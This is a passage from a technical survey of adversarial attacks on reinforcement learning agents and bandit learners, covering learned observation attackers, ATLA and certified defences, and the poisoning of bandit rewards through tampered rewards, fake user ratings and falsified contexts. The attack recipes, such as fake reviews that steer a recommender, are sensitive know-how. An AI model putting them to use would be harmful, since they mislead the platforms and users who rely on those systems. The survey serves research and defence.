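On a simulated humanoid, the strongest attack in the 2020 paper cut plain PPO's score from 5,271 to 884, while the better version of SA-PPO fell from 6,624 to 6,074. None of the attacks in that test used a learned policy to choose false readings, so the true worst-case scores could have been lower.

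### The learned adversary

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues built such an attacker. A neural network receives the robot's true readings and outputs a change to them, which the program trims to fit inside B(s). The victim acts on the altered readings, and PPO trains the attacker's network using the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The attack is black-box in that it needs no access to the victim's weights or gradients, but it does need the true readings and many practice runs.

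The victims were robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner with 17 readings, and Ant is a four-legged robot with 111. For both robots, the attacker could change each reading by up to 0.15 after the readings were scaled to a common range. The strongest earlier attack, Robust Sarsa, learns a Q-function for the frozen victim and uses its gradient to find false readings that lead to low-valued actions.

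On HalfCheetah, a plain PPO agent scored 7,117 without an attack and 5,486 under random noise of the permitted size, a drop of less than a quarter. The Robust Sarsa attack cut the score to 489, and the robot more or less stopped. The learned adversary cut it to −660, and the robot ran backwards. Ordinary sensor noise is therefore a poor guide to what deliberate changes can do.

The smoothed SA-PPO agent's reward fell only from 3,632 to 3,028 under the worst attack. The agent was far more stable than plain PPO, but it earned about half as much reward when there was no attacker.

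### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

Other researchers had trained agents on altered observations, using attacks that followed the gradient of the agent's value estimates. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah, the agent's score still fell from 5,241 to 447 under attack. They suspected that the attacks used in training were too weak, and proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

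1. The agent and the adversary both start as untrained networks.
2. The adversary stays fixed while the agent acts on its false readings, and PPO updates the agent to earn more.
3. The agent then stays fixed while the adversary tries new false readings, and PPO updates the adversary to make the agent earn less.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until training ends.

They gave the agent a memory by using an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. In the strongest version, they also added a smoothing penalty like SA-PPO's. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's score without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

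| Victim | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 5,609 | −886 | 5,696 | −513 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

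Memory alone was no protection, since an agent that has never met false readings has no reason to use its memory to check them. The two robots then differ. On HalfCheetah, alternating training with memory did nearly as well under attack as smoothing, and it kept much more of the normal score. On Ant it reached only 716, while smoothing reached 2,511. With 111 readings to alter, an attacker has many ways to exploit a fragile network, and an adversary that is itself still learning will probably miss most of them during training. The combination did best on both robots, which fits the view that the agents have two separate weaknesses. (On HalfCheetah the ATLA agents also trained for longer than plain PPO, 5 million steps against 2 million. Zhang and colleagues say that extra training doesn't help plain agents against strong attacks.)

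The 4,806 on HalfCheetah came from Robust Sarsa, an older attack. The learned adversary lowered that agent's score only to 5,058, even though Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings for each victim and kept the most damaging. The theory guarantees that a worst-case adversary exists, but a neural network trained for a limited time may not find it.

### The cost to normal performance

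ATLA is meant to prepare agents for the worst case, but most of the adversaries it trains them against are far from optimal. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests training against the strongest adversary available at each stage. The resulting agents lost much less reward under attack than ordinarily trained agents, but they also earned much less without an attack. On HalfCheetah they earned 1,412 without an attack and 1,079 under the worst of six attacks, compared with 5,048 and −213 for ordinary training. On Ant they earned 1,709 and 1,648, compared with 5,381 and −3,107.

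In the three-state example the conflict is unavoidable, because the policy that earns 100 everywhere without an attacker earns nothing with one. Li and colleagues study a narrower case in which every false state in B(s) has the same best action as s. The best ordinary policy is then also the most robust, since it takes that action whichever of these states it sees. If an agent trained in such a case has a poor normal score, the training must be the cause.

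Their explanation is that such training can get stuck at a poor policy. It changes the policy a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score, and stops when no small change helps. A strong adversary sharply lowers the score of any fragile policy, so training can't get from one robust policy to a better one if it has to pass through fragile policies. In one small example, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

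Their remedy, BARPO, uses a milder adversary, which picks the false state that changes the victim's action probabilities the most, whether or not that change is the most harmful. It also mixes in ordinary training. On HalfCheetah the agent earned 4,837 without an attack and 3,181 at worst, and on Ant 5,024 and 2,825. So a good part of the loss did come from the training method, but a real conflict may still remain. The narrow case requires the best action to stay exactly the same across B(s). The gridworld violates this condition, and a running robot presumably does too, because its best motor commands would change at least slightly with its readings.

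An adversary can also be so strong that the agent learns nothing. Imagine a robot that must cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal. If the attacker scrambles its readings in an open field, the robot can recover, but if the attacker does so on the bridge, the robot falls every time and never finds out that crossing pays. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore vary the size of the attack from state to state. They choose a fraction α and require that, after an attack, an agent adapted to it could still earn

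worst-case value + α · (normal value − worst-case value).

If a state is worth 100 normally and 20 under the strongest attack, α = 0.6 means that the agent must still be able to earn at least 68 under the attack. In practice nobody knows these values, so a network estimates how much a slowly updated copy of the agent would earn under attacks of different sizes. The attacker picks a size at random and mostly stays within the largest one that meets the requirement.

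Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size resisted attacks of that size well, but not attacks that were much smaller or larger. Training on random sizes gave broader protection. The agent trained with α = 0.6 did even better at every attack size, and it also scored higher without an attack. The evidence is still limited because the tests used one robot and three training runs per setting, and the main results rely on an attack that follows gradients instead of learning a strategy.

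Another drawback of ATLA is that the adversary needs its own practice runs. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* avoids these with a method called Advis, which reuses runs that the agent has already made without an attacker. For each recorded action, the program calculates how much an attack could have lowered the action's probability if it was a good one, or raised it if it was a bad one. If the agent took a good action with probability 0.5 and an attack could have cut this to 0.4, the ratio is 0.8. Multiplying the ratios along a run gives a weight for its rewards, and the weighted average estimates the reward the agent would have received under attack. Training then raises this estimate or narrows the gap between it and the normal score.

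The weights shrink or grow very quickly. After ten steps with a ratio of 0.8, a weight is 0.11, and after a hundred it is almost zero. Advis therefore works with short stretches of each run and gradually raises the permitted attack size. Of the six defences tested, it had the best worst-case score on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, it scored 4,111 in the worst case and 4,781 without an attack. On the one-legged Hopper, however, its score of 2,600 without an attack was the lowest of the six, so the defence can still lower normal performance.

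### How hard the evaluators tried

Each attack on a defended agent gives an upper limit on its worst-case score, and a stronger attack can only lower that limit. Li and colleagues trained an SA-PPO agent to control Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and it scored 4,875 without an attack. An attack designed to cause the largest immediate change in the agent's action reduced the score to 4,833, a loss of less than 1%, so an evaluator who tried only that attack would have called the agent almost immune. The 2021 learned adversary cut the score to 3,356, and an attack called PA-AD cut it to 997.

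PA-AD (2022) splits the attack into two steps. A learned policy chooses the worst action for the victim to take now, and a gradient calculation then finds a false observation that pushes the victim towards that action. The policy is easier to learn because it outputs only motor commands, eight numbers for Ant, instead of changes to 111 readings. However, the gradient calculation requires the victim's gradients, which the 2021 adversary did not need.

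The settings used to train an attacker matter as much as its design. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* describes a test of six defences against PA-AD attackers trained with 432 different settings. The most damaging 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with the most damaging 5% against another. Reusing the settings that broke an older defence may therefore make a new one look robust only because the attackers were badly tuned for it. The paper's main evaluation used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200, and took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. Average scores were also misleading, because the agent with the best average over the 432 attackers failed catastrophically against a few of them.

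Published scores for the same defence therefore vary. At the same attack size on HalfCheetah, the SA smoothing defence had a worst-case score of 3,028 in the 2021 tests, 1,443 in Li and colleagues' tests, and 3,796 in the 2026 tests with 2,328 attackers. The ranking of defences can change too. WocaR, which trains an extra network to estimate worst-case returns, beat smoothing in the 2025 tests with 2,270 but scored −89 in 2026. ATLA without memory or smoothing fell from 2,170 in 2021 to 343 in 2026. Stronger attacks explain only part of this variation. Each team also trained its own agents with its own settings, so scores from different papers can't safely be compared.

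Common benchmarks are meant to solve this problem. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) released a library that runs any combination of agent, attack and defence through the same procedure. They tried 192 combinations on a lunar lander and a motorway driving task. Some popular defences did more damage than the attacks they were meant to stop, but averaging the last three observations worked consistently well.

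The defences in this benchmark all clean up the observation before it reaches a frozen policy, and its three attacks all use gradients. The library computes each attack on the policy alone and applies the defence afterwards, so the attacks do not account for the averaging. An attacker trained against the policy and defence together might learn, for instance, to push three observations in a row in the same direction. Mohan and colleagues have made defences easier to compare, but a high score on their benchmark is little evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker that learns.

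### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no attack within B(s), including those nobody has tried, can change the victim's action, or change it by more than some amount. Zhang and colleagues obtained certificates for Atari agents trained with SA-DQN, which applies their smoothing idea to deep Q-networks. Convex relaxation bounds each action's Q-value over all images whose pixels lie within 1/255 of the true ones. If the favoured action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, none of these images can change the agent's choice.

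| Game | SA-DQN score, no attack | SA-DQN score under attack | Share of actions with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Attacks of the same size reduced an ordinary DQN agent to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, and to 0 in Freeway. Another version of SA-DQN, trained against attacks found by search instead of using calculated limits, also scored a perfect 21 in Pong under attack. But it had no certificates for any of its actions, so a better attack might still have beaten it.

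If every action in a run is certified, the score is certified too, because an attack can't change the run. If even one action isn't certified, an attack that changes it can take the game into states that nobody checked, so the 98.4% for BankHeist doesn't guarantee 98.4% of the score. The robots' commands vary continuously, so the calculation can only limit how much an attack changes each command. Working out the combined effect of many small changes over a whole run is much harder, and Zhang and colleagues consider a certified total reward impossible for most tasks.

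### Changes beyond the perturbation set

Every certificate holds only for a particular B(s). For images, B(s) has usually meant small changes to each pixel, which don't change what the picture shows. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many defences look strong only because of this restriction. In their main example, a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it. Their attack, SHIFT, deletes the pedestrian from the image, whereas faint noise leaves the pedestrian visible, so a decent defence can recover the true picture.

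SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step.

1. Before the attack, the model learns from normal play to generate the next frame from the last few frames and actions.
2. During the attack, it generates a frame that fits the recent history.
3. At each step of the generation, the victim's own Q-function steers the image towards one that will make the victim choose a bad action for the true state.
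4. A second network, trained to recognise normal frames, pulls the image back if it starts to look unnatural.

One version, SHIFT-O, continues from the true history and changes details such as the pedestrian. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames it has already shown, so the victim sees a consistent but false journey in which, for example, the car has already passed the crossing. The attacker is powerful because it knows the true state at every moment and has full knowledge of the victim's policy and defences.

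In Freeway, where an undefended agent normally scores 34, Sun and colleagues cut an SA-DQN agent's score to 19 with either version of their attack. In Pong, they cut one to about −21. This doesn't contradict the certificates for Pong, because the attack uses images well outside the 1/255 limit. Defences that use diffusion models to clean up the image did little better. One of them, DP-DQN, scored 29 in Freeway when the attacker could change each pixel by 15/255, but only 22 against SHIFT-O and 11 against SHIFT-I.

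Widening B(s) does little to solve the problem. If it allows the attacker to delete pedestrians, the same image can come from an empty crossing or an occupied one, and a policy that sees only that image has to brake at every crossing or sometimes hit someone. The victim needs information that the attacker doesn't control. Such information could expose SHIFT-I, because the false trajectory it shows the victim drifts so far from the real one that a single true frame is enough to reveal the attack, if it arrives before the crash.

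## Steering a bandit by altering its rewards

While the victim is still learning, an attacker can do lasting damage by changing only the rewards. Jun and colleagues asked how little an attacker has to change them to make a bandit learner adopt a bad arm. In their set-up, each round goes as follows.

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The environment draws a reward r⁰ from that arm's fixed distribution.
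3. The attacker sees the arm and the reward, and chooses a number α.
4. The learner receives r⁰ − α and updates its estimates, unaware that anything has happened.

The attack cost is the sum of the sizes of the α's. The attacker wants the learner to pull a target arm, which isn't the best one, in all but o(T) of the T rounds, at a total cost of o(T), where o(T) means any quantity that grows more slowly than T. Over a long run, the learner therefore pulls the target in almost every round, and the average cost per round goes to zero.

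An attacker who alters a bandit's rewards has to be inside the system. Large websites often choose articles, collect clicks and update the policy on separate machines. Jun and colleagues imagine an attacker who breaks in where the system matches clicks to articles, or where it sends the results to the learner.

### The oracle attack

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's true mean reward. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack because a real attacker wouldn't know the means. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by slightly more than the gap between that arm's mean and the target's. The attacker never changes the target arm's rewards.

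To the learner, this looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. A no-regret learner therefore settles on the target and visits the other arms less and less often. The attacker alters rewards only on those visits. If the learner's regret grows like log T, each of the other arms gets on the order of log T visits, and the total change to the rewards is on the order of log T times the sum of the gaps.

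Suppose the target arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and the only other arm has a mean of 0.6. The attacker subtracts 0.2 from each of the other arm's rewards, so that its mean appears to be 0.4. If the learner pulls that arm 1,000 times in a million rounds, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The attacker could instead add 0.2 to each of the target's rewards, so that its mean appears to be 0.7. The gap between the arms is again 0.1, and the learner still settles on the target. But the attacker now has to alter the rewards in the other 999,000 rounds, for a total change of 0.2 × 999,000 = 199,800.

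The learner loses 0.1 in each of those 999,000 rounds, or 99,900 in all, while in the version of the attack that needs less tampering, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of only 200. This total is small because the learner is efficient and rarely goes back to the rival. The attacker would have to change the rewards by more if the learner kept going back.

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards could guess a constant and subtract it from every reward that doesn't come from the target arm. This succeeds only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between another arm's mean and the target's, since otherwise some other arm still looks best. A constant that is much too large changes the rewards more than necessary each time another arm is pulled.

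### Estimating the means along the way

The attacker sees each reward before altering it and can therefore keep honest averages. The question is how far to trust them. Jun and colleagues use the confidence bound

β(N) = √[ (2σ²/N) · log( π²KN² / 3δ ) ],

where N is the number of pulls of an arm, K the number of arms and σ the noise level of the rewards, which the attacker has to know. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's honest average stays within β(N) of its true mean in every round. For two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, β is about 0.054 after 100 pulls and 0.007 after 10,000.

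Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker follows one rule. Each time the learner pulls another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring the learner's average for that arm down to

target's average − 2β(number of target pulls).

The factor of two keeps the target's average above the rival's even if the target's average is now as much as β above its true mean and later falls to β below it. Suppose the target has averaged 0.50 over 100 pulls, which puts the rival's ceiling at about 0.39. If the rival has a recorded average of 0.39 after nine pulls and the tenth earns 0.60, the attacker subtracts 0.21 from that reward.

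This makes the learner choose the target whenever it exploits. Its random exploration is beyond the attacker's control, and the cost depends on how much of it there is. If ε falls in proportion to 1/t, the learner explores about log T times, and for large T the attack costs on the order of

(sum of the gaps) · log T + σK · √(log T),

leaving out factors of log log T, which hardly grow at all. If ε is constant, the exploration never tapers off, and the attacker's bill grows in proportion to T.

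UCB needs a different margin. An arm's exploration bonus, here 3σ√(log t / N), creeps up while the learner ignores it, so an average slightly below the target's won't keep a rival away for long. The attacker therefore pushes the rival's average down by a further amount Δ₀. The learner goes back to the rival only when the rival's bonus exceeds Δ₀, which requires

N < 9σ² · log t / Δ₀².

The bandit therefore pulls each rival arm at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · log T times. When Δ₀ = σ, that limit is 147 pulls in ten million rounds, and the attacker changes the rewards by a total on the order of (sum of the gaps + σK) · log T.

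Jun and colleagues tested both attacks on two-armed bandits with Gaussian noise. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms' mean rewards, epsilon-greedy pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB pulled the worse arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 pulls without it. Most of the total change to UCB's rewards came near the start, when a few large changes lowered the better arm's average so much that UCB avoided it for a very long time.

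### An attack on any good learner

These attackers don't know the environment's means, but they do know which algorithm the victim runs. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed that requirement. (They also attacked learners that train on stored logs.) Their online attack, ACE, returns to the oracle's idea and replaces the unknown gap with the largest gap that the honest data allow. When the learner pulls a rival, the attacker subtracts

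(rival's honest average + β) − (target's honest average − β),

or nothing if this is negative. With a rival at 0.60 give or take 0.05 and a target at 0.50 give or take 0.02, the attacker subtracts 0.65 − 0.48 = 0.17. As the data accumulate, the two β's shrink and the subtraction approaches the true gap.

This rule does not depend on the learner's method. Liu and Shroff argue that it will lead any learner with logarithmic regret to choose the target arm, with a total change to the rewards on the order of log T. In their simulations of 100,000 rounds, ACE required slightly more total change than the tailored attack against epsilon-greedy and much more against UCB. ACE corrects each reward separately, so it must make another change every time UCB tries the rival arm again, whereas the tailored attack makes large early changes that prevent most of those later trials.

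Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) identified a gap in the proof in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*. The subtraction shrinks over time, so the rival's apparent rewards drift upwards. A regret guarantee for fixed distributions doesn't cover drifting ones, so the claim about "any good learner" doesn't follow. Garcelon and colleagues repair the argument for cases where every arm's mean lies between 0 and 1. Their attacker replaces each reward from a rival with random noise that has a mean of zero. The distributions are then fixed, the target is the best arm as long as its mean is above zero, and the guarantee applies. The repair requires larger changes to the rewards, since a rival at 0.6 now has to come down by 0.6 instead of slightly more than 0.1. It may also be unnecessary in practice. In simulations with one million rounds, the drifting version got every learner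 they tried to pull the target more than 99.4% of the time on average, and the fixed version more than 97.8%.

Algorithms for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, do nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight, whatever sequence the rewards follow. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, proved that an attacker can still make any no-regret learner of this kind pull the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, while changing the rewards by a total of only o(T). This bound is weaker than log T, but it also covers environments that keep changing. The name "adversarial" is misleading here, because these algorithms guarantee a good result only on the rewards they receive. If an attacker has falsified those rewards, the learner can still do terribly on the true ones.

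### How cheap an attack on UCB can be

Jun and colleagues noticed that an attacker who knows T in advance can steer UCB with less total change to the rewards by choosing a margin so large that each rival arm is pulled only a few times. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack that achieves this reduction without knowing T.

To see where it comes from, suppose a rival has had c visits. To keep it below the target until round T, the attacker must lower its average by the gap Δ plus its bonus, 3σ√(log T / c). Lowering an average over c visits means changing the rewards by c times as much in total, so the cost is

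c · Δ + 3σ · √(c · log T).

Both terms grow with c, so the attacker should suppress the rival arm as early as possible, before the learner has collected many rewards that the attacker must offset.

In Zuo's attack the margin grows with each visit. After the n-th visit to a rival, the attacker brings its average below the target's by 3σ · 1.1ⁿ plus the usual 2β. Once 1.1ⁿ reaches √(log T), no bonus can overcome the margin before round T. This takes 15 visits for ten million rounds and 19 for a hundred trillion. The total change to the rewards is on the order of Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps, again apart from log log factors. Over that range of T, √(log T) rises only from 4.0 to 5.7.

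Zuo also proved lower bounds on the total amount by which any successful attack must change the rewards. Against UCB with two arms, the minimum is on the order of Δ + σ√(log T), so Zuo's attack is optimal up to log log factors. Against epsilon-greedy with ε falling as 1/t, the minimum is on the order of Δ · log T, which the attack by Jun and colleagues already achieves.

An attacker therefore needs to alter rewards less to corrupt UCB, the more sophisticated learner, than to corrupt epsilon-greedy. UCB uses its data to decide where to explore, so an attacker who controls the data can stop the exploration. Epsilon-greedy explores at random, so it pulls the rival arm about log T times regardless of what it has recorded, and the attacker must offset the true reward each time.

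### Rewards with a floor

This reduction depends on the attacker being able to report any number as a reward. Suppose the rewards are clicks and σ = 0.5, a valid noise level for any reward between 0 and 1. To keep the learner from choosing a rival arm again for ten million rounds after trying it once, the attacker would have to push that arm's average reward 3 × 0.5 × 4.0 = 6 below the target's. If the target's average is 0.5, the learner would have to accept a reported reward of −5.5 clicks.

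*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the case where every reported reward must lie between 0 and 1. The simplest attack, reporting 0 whenever the learner pulls any arm but the target, still succeeds. Against UCB, it requires contamination on the order of (K − 1) · log T / μ², where μ is the target's mean. The attacker needs no estimates, but the bound grows quickly as μ falls and is a hundred times as large at μ = 0.05 as at μ = 0.5.

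The square-root discount disappears, however. Rangi and colleagues proved that, once t is large enough, UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, including one that an attacker has designed. An arm at the floor can't fall any further, so its bonus eventually brings the learner back. The attacker has to spoil a decent share of those visits, and if the total change stays well below log T, UCB's regret remains sublinear. The minimum cost is thus on the order of log T. Bounds on the rewards protect UCB a little, though log T is still tiny next to the loss. (Rangi and colleagues also let the learner check some rewards against the truth, and about log T checks are enough to restore its normal regret.)

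### Fake users

All these attackers can rewrite every reward on its way to the learner. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives the attacker too much power, because nobody can overwrite the ratings that real diners give a restaurant. They argue that it also gives the attacker too little, because anyone can open fake accounts and rate any restaurant at any time, not only the one the app has just recommended. Their attacker can therefore add fake records, each with a rating the app allows, but can't change genuine ones.

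The attack on UCB goes like this.

1. The attacker waits until the learner has pulled a rival log T / δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a number that the attacker chooses.
2. The attacker sets a ceiling ℓ somewhat below the target's average: ℓ = target's average − 2β − 3σδ₀.
3. The attacker adds enough records with the lowest possible rating to bring the rival's average down to ℓ.

If a rival has 1,000 genuine ratings averaging 0.6, the attacker needs 500 fake zeros to lower the average to a ceiling of 0.4, since 600/1,500 = 0.4. The fake ratings also raise the rival's count, N, which shrinks its exploration bonus, 3σ√(log t / N). The learner returns to the rival only when this bonus exceeds 3σδ₀, which can't happen before round exp(N · δ₀²). If N is at least log T / δ₀², the learner doesn't return before the run ends at round T. One batch per rival is therefore enough, and the number of fake users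 grows only like log T.

A flood of bad reviews on one day might look suspicious, so Zeng and colleagues also designed a version that uses small batches with a pause after each. They tested both versions on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with the least popular film as the target. Over a million rounds, each attack made UCB choose that film 99.68% of the time. At δ₀ = 0.2, the attacker lets the learner choose each of the other nine films 346 times before acting, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%.

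When the same fake ratings arrived at random moments, the learner chose the target only 0.02% of the time. Presumably most of them came too late, when the best film had so many genuine ratings that a few hundred zeros hardly changed its average. An attacker with fake users doesn't need access to the reward channel, but does need to know the current ratings and how often the learner has pulled each arm.

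Real platforms may be harder to attack than the learner in this model. In the model, genuine ratings arrive only for the item the learner has just chosen. On a real platform, diners also review restaurants that nobody recommended to them, and those honest reviews dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues note that if the number of such reviews grows in proportion to T, the number of fake ones the attacker needs may too. Their learner also uses every record, whereas a real platform would filter some out.

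### When the target is already at the bottom

Fake bad reviews can't push a rival below the lowest possible rating. If the target is just above that minimum, the attacker has no room to push the rivals below it, so the rule "lower the rivals, leave the target alone" no longer works. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, for an attacker who can add fake records only before the system goes live. The attacker adds them to the log of past interactions that many systems start from.

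Say ratings run from 0 to 1 and the target's mean is practically 0. The attacker wants to keep the target's average at some small height ρ for the whole run. Genuine ratings near zero will pour in and dilute the fakes, so this takes about ρT fake top ratings. Each of the K − 1 rivals must then have an exploration bonus of less than ρ, even with an average of zero, which takes about 9σ² · log T / ρ² fake bottom ratings. The total is

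ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) · log T / ρ².

A larger ρ increases the first term and decreases the second. The total is smallest when two thirds of the fake ratings go to the target and one third to its rivals, and it then grows like T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3). For ten arms, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, ρ is about 0.08, which requires roughly 82,000 fake ratings for the target and 41,000 for its rivals. Although the total is sublinear in T, in this example it is still about an eighth of the whole run.

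Zeng and colleagues proved that no substantially smaller attack can make UCB choose such a target in every round, and that any attack of this size must divide its fakes in about the same way. In their test on MovieLens, the target was the film *Glitter*, with 11 positive ratings out of 669. The learner chose it in every round after going live. An attack that could intervene throughout the run, but only by lowering other films' rewards, still left the learner choosing those films in nearly half of the run's million rounds.

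This matches the behavior of real sellers, who tend to buy five-star reviews for their own products. It also qualifies the earlier calculation, in which raising the target's reward by a fixed 0.2 in every round added up to 199,800. Here the increase is much smaller and shrinks as T grows, so the total stays sublinear in T. For a target well above the floor, the earlier rule still holds, and on the order of K log T fakes are enough.

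### False descriptions of readers

A contextual bandit offers one more thing to falsify, namely the description of the reader. Garcelon and colleagues studied learners that assume a linear model, in which each article has its own list of coefficients and the expected reward is the sum of the reader's features, each multiplied by its coefficient. Attacks on the rewards carry over easily, because lowering one article's rewards leaves the estimates for the others alone. (When arms share their coefficients, this is no longer true, and some targets become hard to enforce.)

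Their attack on contexts leaves the rewards unchanged. The victim is LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear models, and the attacker knows all of the victim's estimates. Suppose there is a single feature with a value of 1, and its coefficient is 0.6 for the rival article and 0.5 for the target. When LinUCB is about to show the rival, the attacker reports the feature as 4. The reader still clicks with probability 0.6, so LinUCB estimates the rival's coefficient as 0.6/4 = 0.15. For the next reader whose feature really is 1, it predicts a click probability of 0.15 for the rival and 0.5 for the target.

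The false description doesn't change which article this reader sees. Multiplying the features by four multiplies every article's estimate and bonus by four, so the ranking stays the same and LinUCB still shows the rival. All the harm comes through the update, whereas the altered pixels and robot readings changed the action immediately and left the policy as it was.

Garcelon and colleagues proved that, if the descriptions are small enough to leave room for the enlargement, the total change the attacker makes grows only like a power of log T. They then ran the attack for a million rounds on simulated data, the Jester joke ratings and MovieLens. The attacker's targets were 30% of the arms, and it aimed to make the learner choose any one of them. The table gives the share of rounds in which the learner chose a target arm, first without the attack and then with it.

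| Learner | Simulated data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9%, then 98.6% | 26.6%, then 98.4% | 31.1%, then 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25.7%, then 89.7% | 25.9%, then 99.9% | 31.8%, then 99.9% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2%, then 30.9% | 26.1%, then 97.3% | 33.2%, then 98.8% |

The proof covers only LinUCB, because the attacker must know in advance which arm the learner will choose. Thompson sampling draws its estimates at random from the plausible range and picks whichever arm then looks best. That randomness almost defeated the attack on simulated data but gave hardly any protection on the real ratings.

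An attacker may also control just one reader's computer, for example through malware that edits the browsing history. The attacker wants the target article shown to that reader, so the false description has to change the bandit's choice during the same visit. Against LinUCB, this works only if the target would beat every other article for some possible description, even an unrealistic one. When Garcelon and colleagues solved the attacker's problem in full, LinUCB showed the target on 88% of that reader's visits in the simulated data and on more than 99.9% in the other two collections, compared with less than 0.5% normally. The attacker has to falsify the description at nearly every visit, so the total amount of falsification grows in proportion to the number of visits.

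These attackers can look inside the learner. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) instead considers an attacker who targets learners that use neural networks and sees only the true contexts and the arms chosen.

1. The attacker trains a copy of the victim on its recent choices, and retrains it regularly because the victim keeps learning.
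2. The attacker picks the rounds that look most worthwhile, typically 200 out of 5,000.
3. In those rounds, the attacker follows the copy's gradient to find a small change to the context that favours the arm with the lowest estimated reward.
4. The attacker watches what the victim does and adjusts the balance between force and stealth. This is a bandit problem too, and the attacker solves it with a form of UCB.

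In Telikani and Gandomi's guarantee, unlike the earlier ones, the victim's regret grows in proportion to the number of attacked rounds, so the attacker has to keep attacking to keep doing damage. Jun and colleagues' attacker forces a loss proportional to T while changing the rewards by a total on the order of log T.

On restaurant data from Yelp, the attack succeeded 79% of the time against NeuralUCB, which picks its arm by a fixed rule, and 66% of the time against NeuralTS, which randomises its choice. It succeeded 53% of the time against R-NeuralUCB, which is designed to give less weight to suspicious data. Against this learner, the attacker put less effort into force and more into avoiding detection.

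## Bandit algorithms that tolerate corrupted rewards

In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) proved that a bandit algorithm can survive a good deal of tampering. They built a learner whose regret grows only in proportion to the amount of corruption. In the same year, Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker can hijack UCB with little tampering. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different attackers and count the attacker's changes differently. Researchers have since strengthened both.

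### A budget for corruption

Lykouris and colleagues use click fraud as a motivating example. A bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up an ad but never clicks on it, so the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad takes its place.

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws an honest reward between 0 and 1 for every arm, including those the learner won't pull.
3. The attacker sees the probabilities, the honest rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds, and may change the reward of any arm.
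4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and receives that arm's reward, altered or not.

The attacker therefore commits before the draw. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the corruption budget C is the total over all rounds:

The total corruption C is the largest absolute difference between the altered and honest rewards of any arm in each round, summed over rounds 1 to T.

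If the attacker lowers one arm's reward by 0.3 and another's by 0.1, the round adds 0.3 to C, even if the learner pulls a third arm. The learner doesn't know C.

### The layered algorithm

Lykouris and colleagues started from active arm elimination, an algorithm similar to UCB. The learner pulls the arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward falls below another's by more than chance would explain. Dropping an arm with gap Δ takes about (log T)/Δ² pulls of that arm. An attacker who corrupts the rewards from those early pulls can make the learner drop the best arm permanently.

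A learner that knew C could add C/n to its margin of error for an average over n pulls, because C units of corruption can move that average by at most C/n. With C = 100, the added margin is 0.1 after 1,000 pulls and 0.01 after 10,000. But the wider margin makes the learner pull bad arms more often, which lowers its total reward even if nobody attacks.

Random sampling avoids most of this loss. The learner runs a second, slower copy of the elimination procedure and uses it in only one round out of C, chosen at random. The attacker can't predict which rounds will use the slow copy, so on average only one of the C units of corruption enters its records.

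Because C is unknown, the full algorithm runs about log₂ T copies, or layers, each half as busy as the one before.

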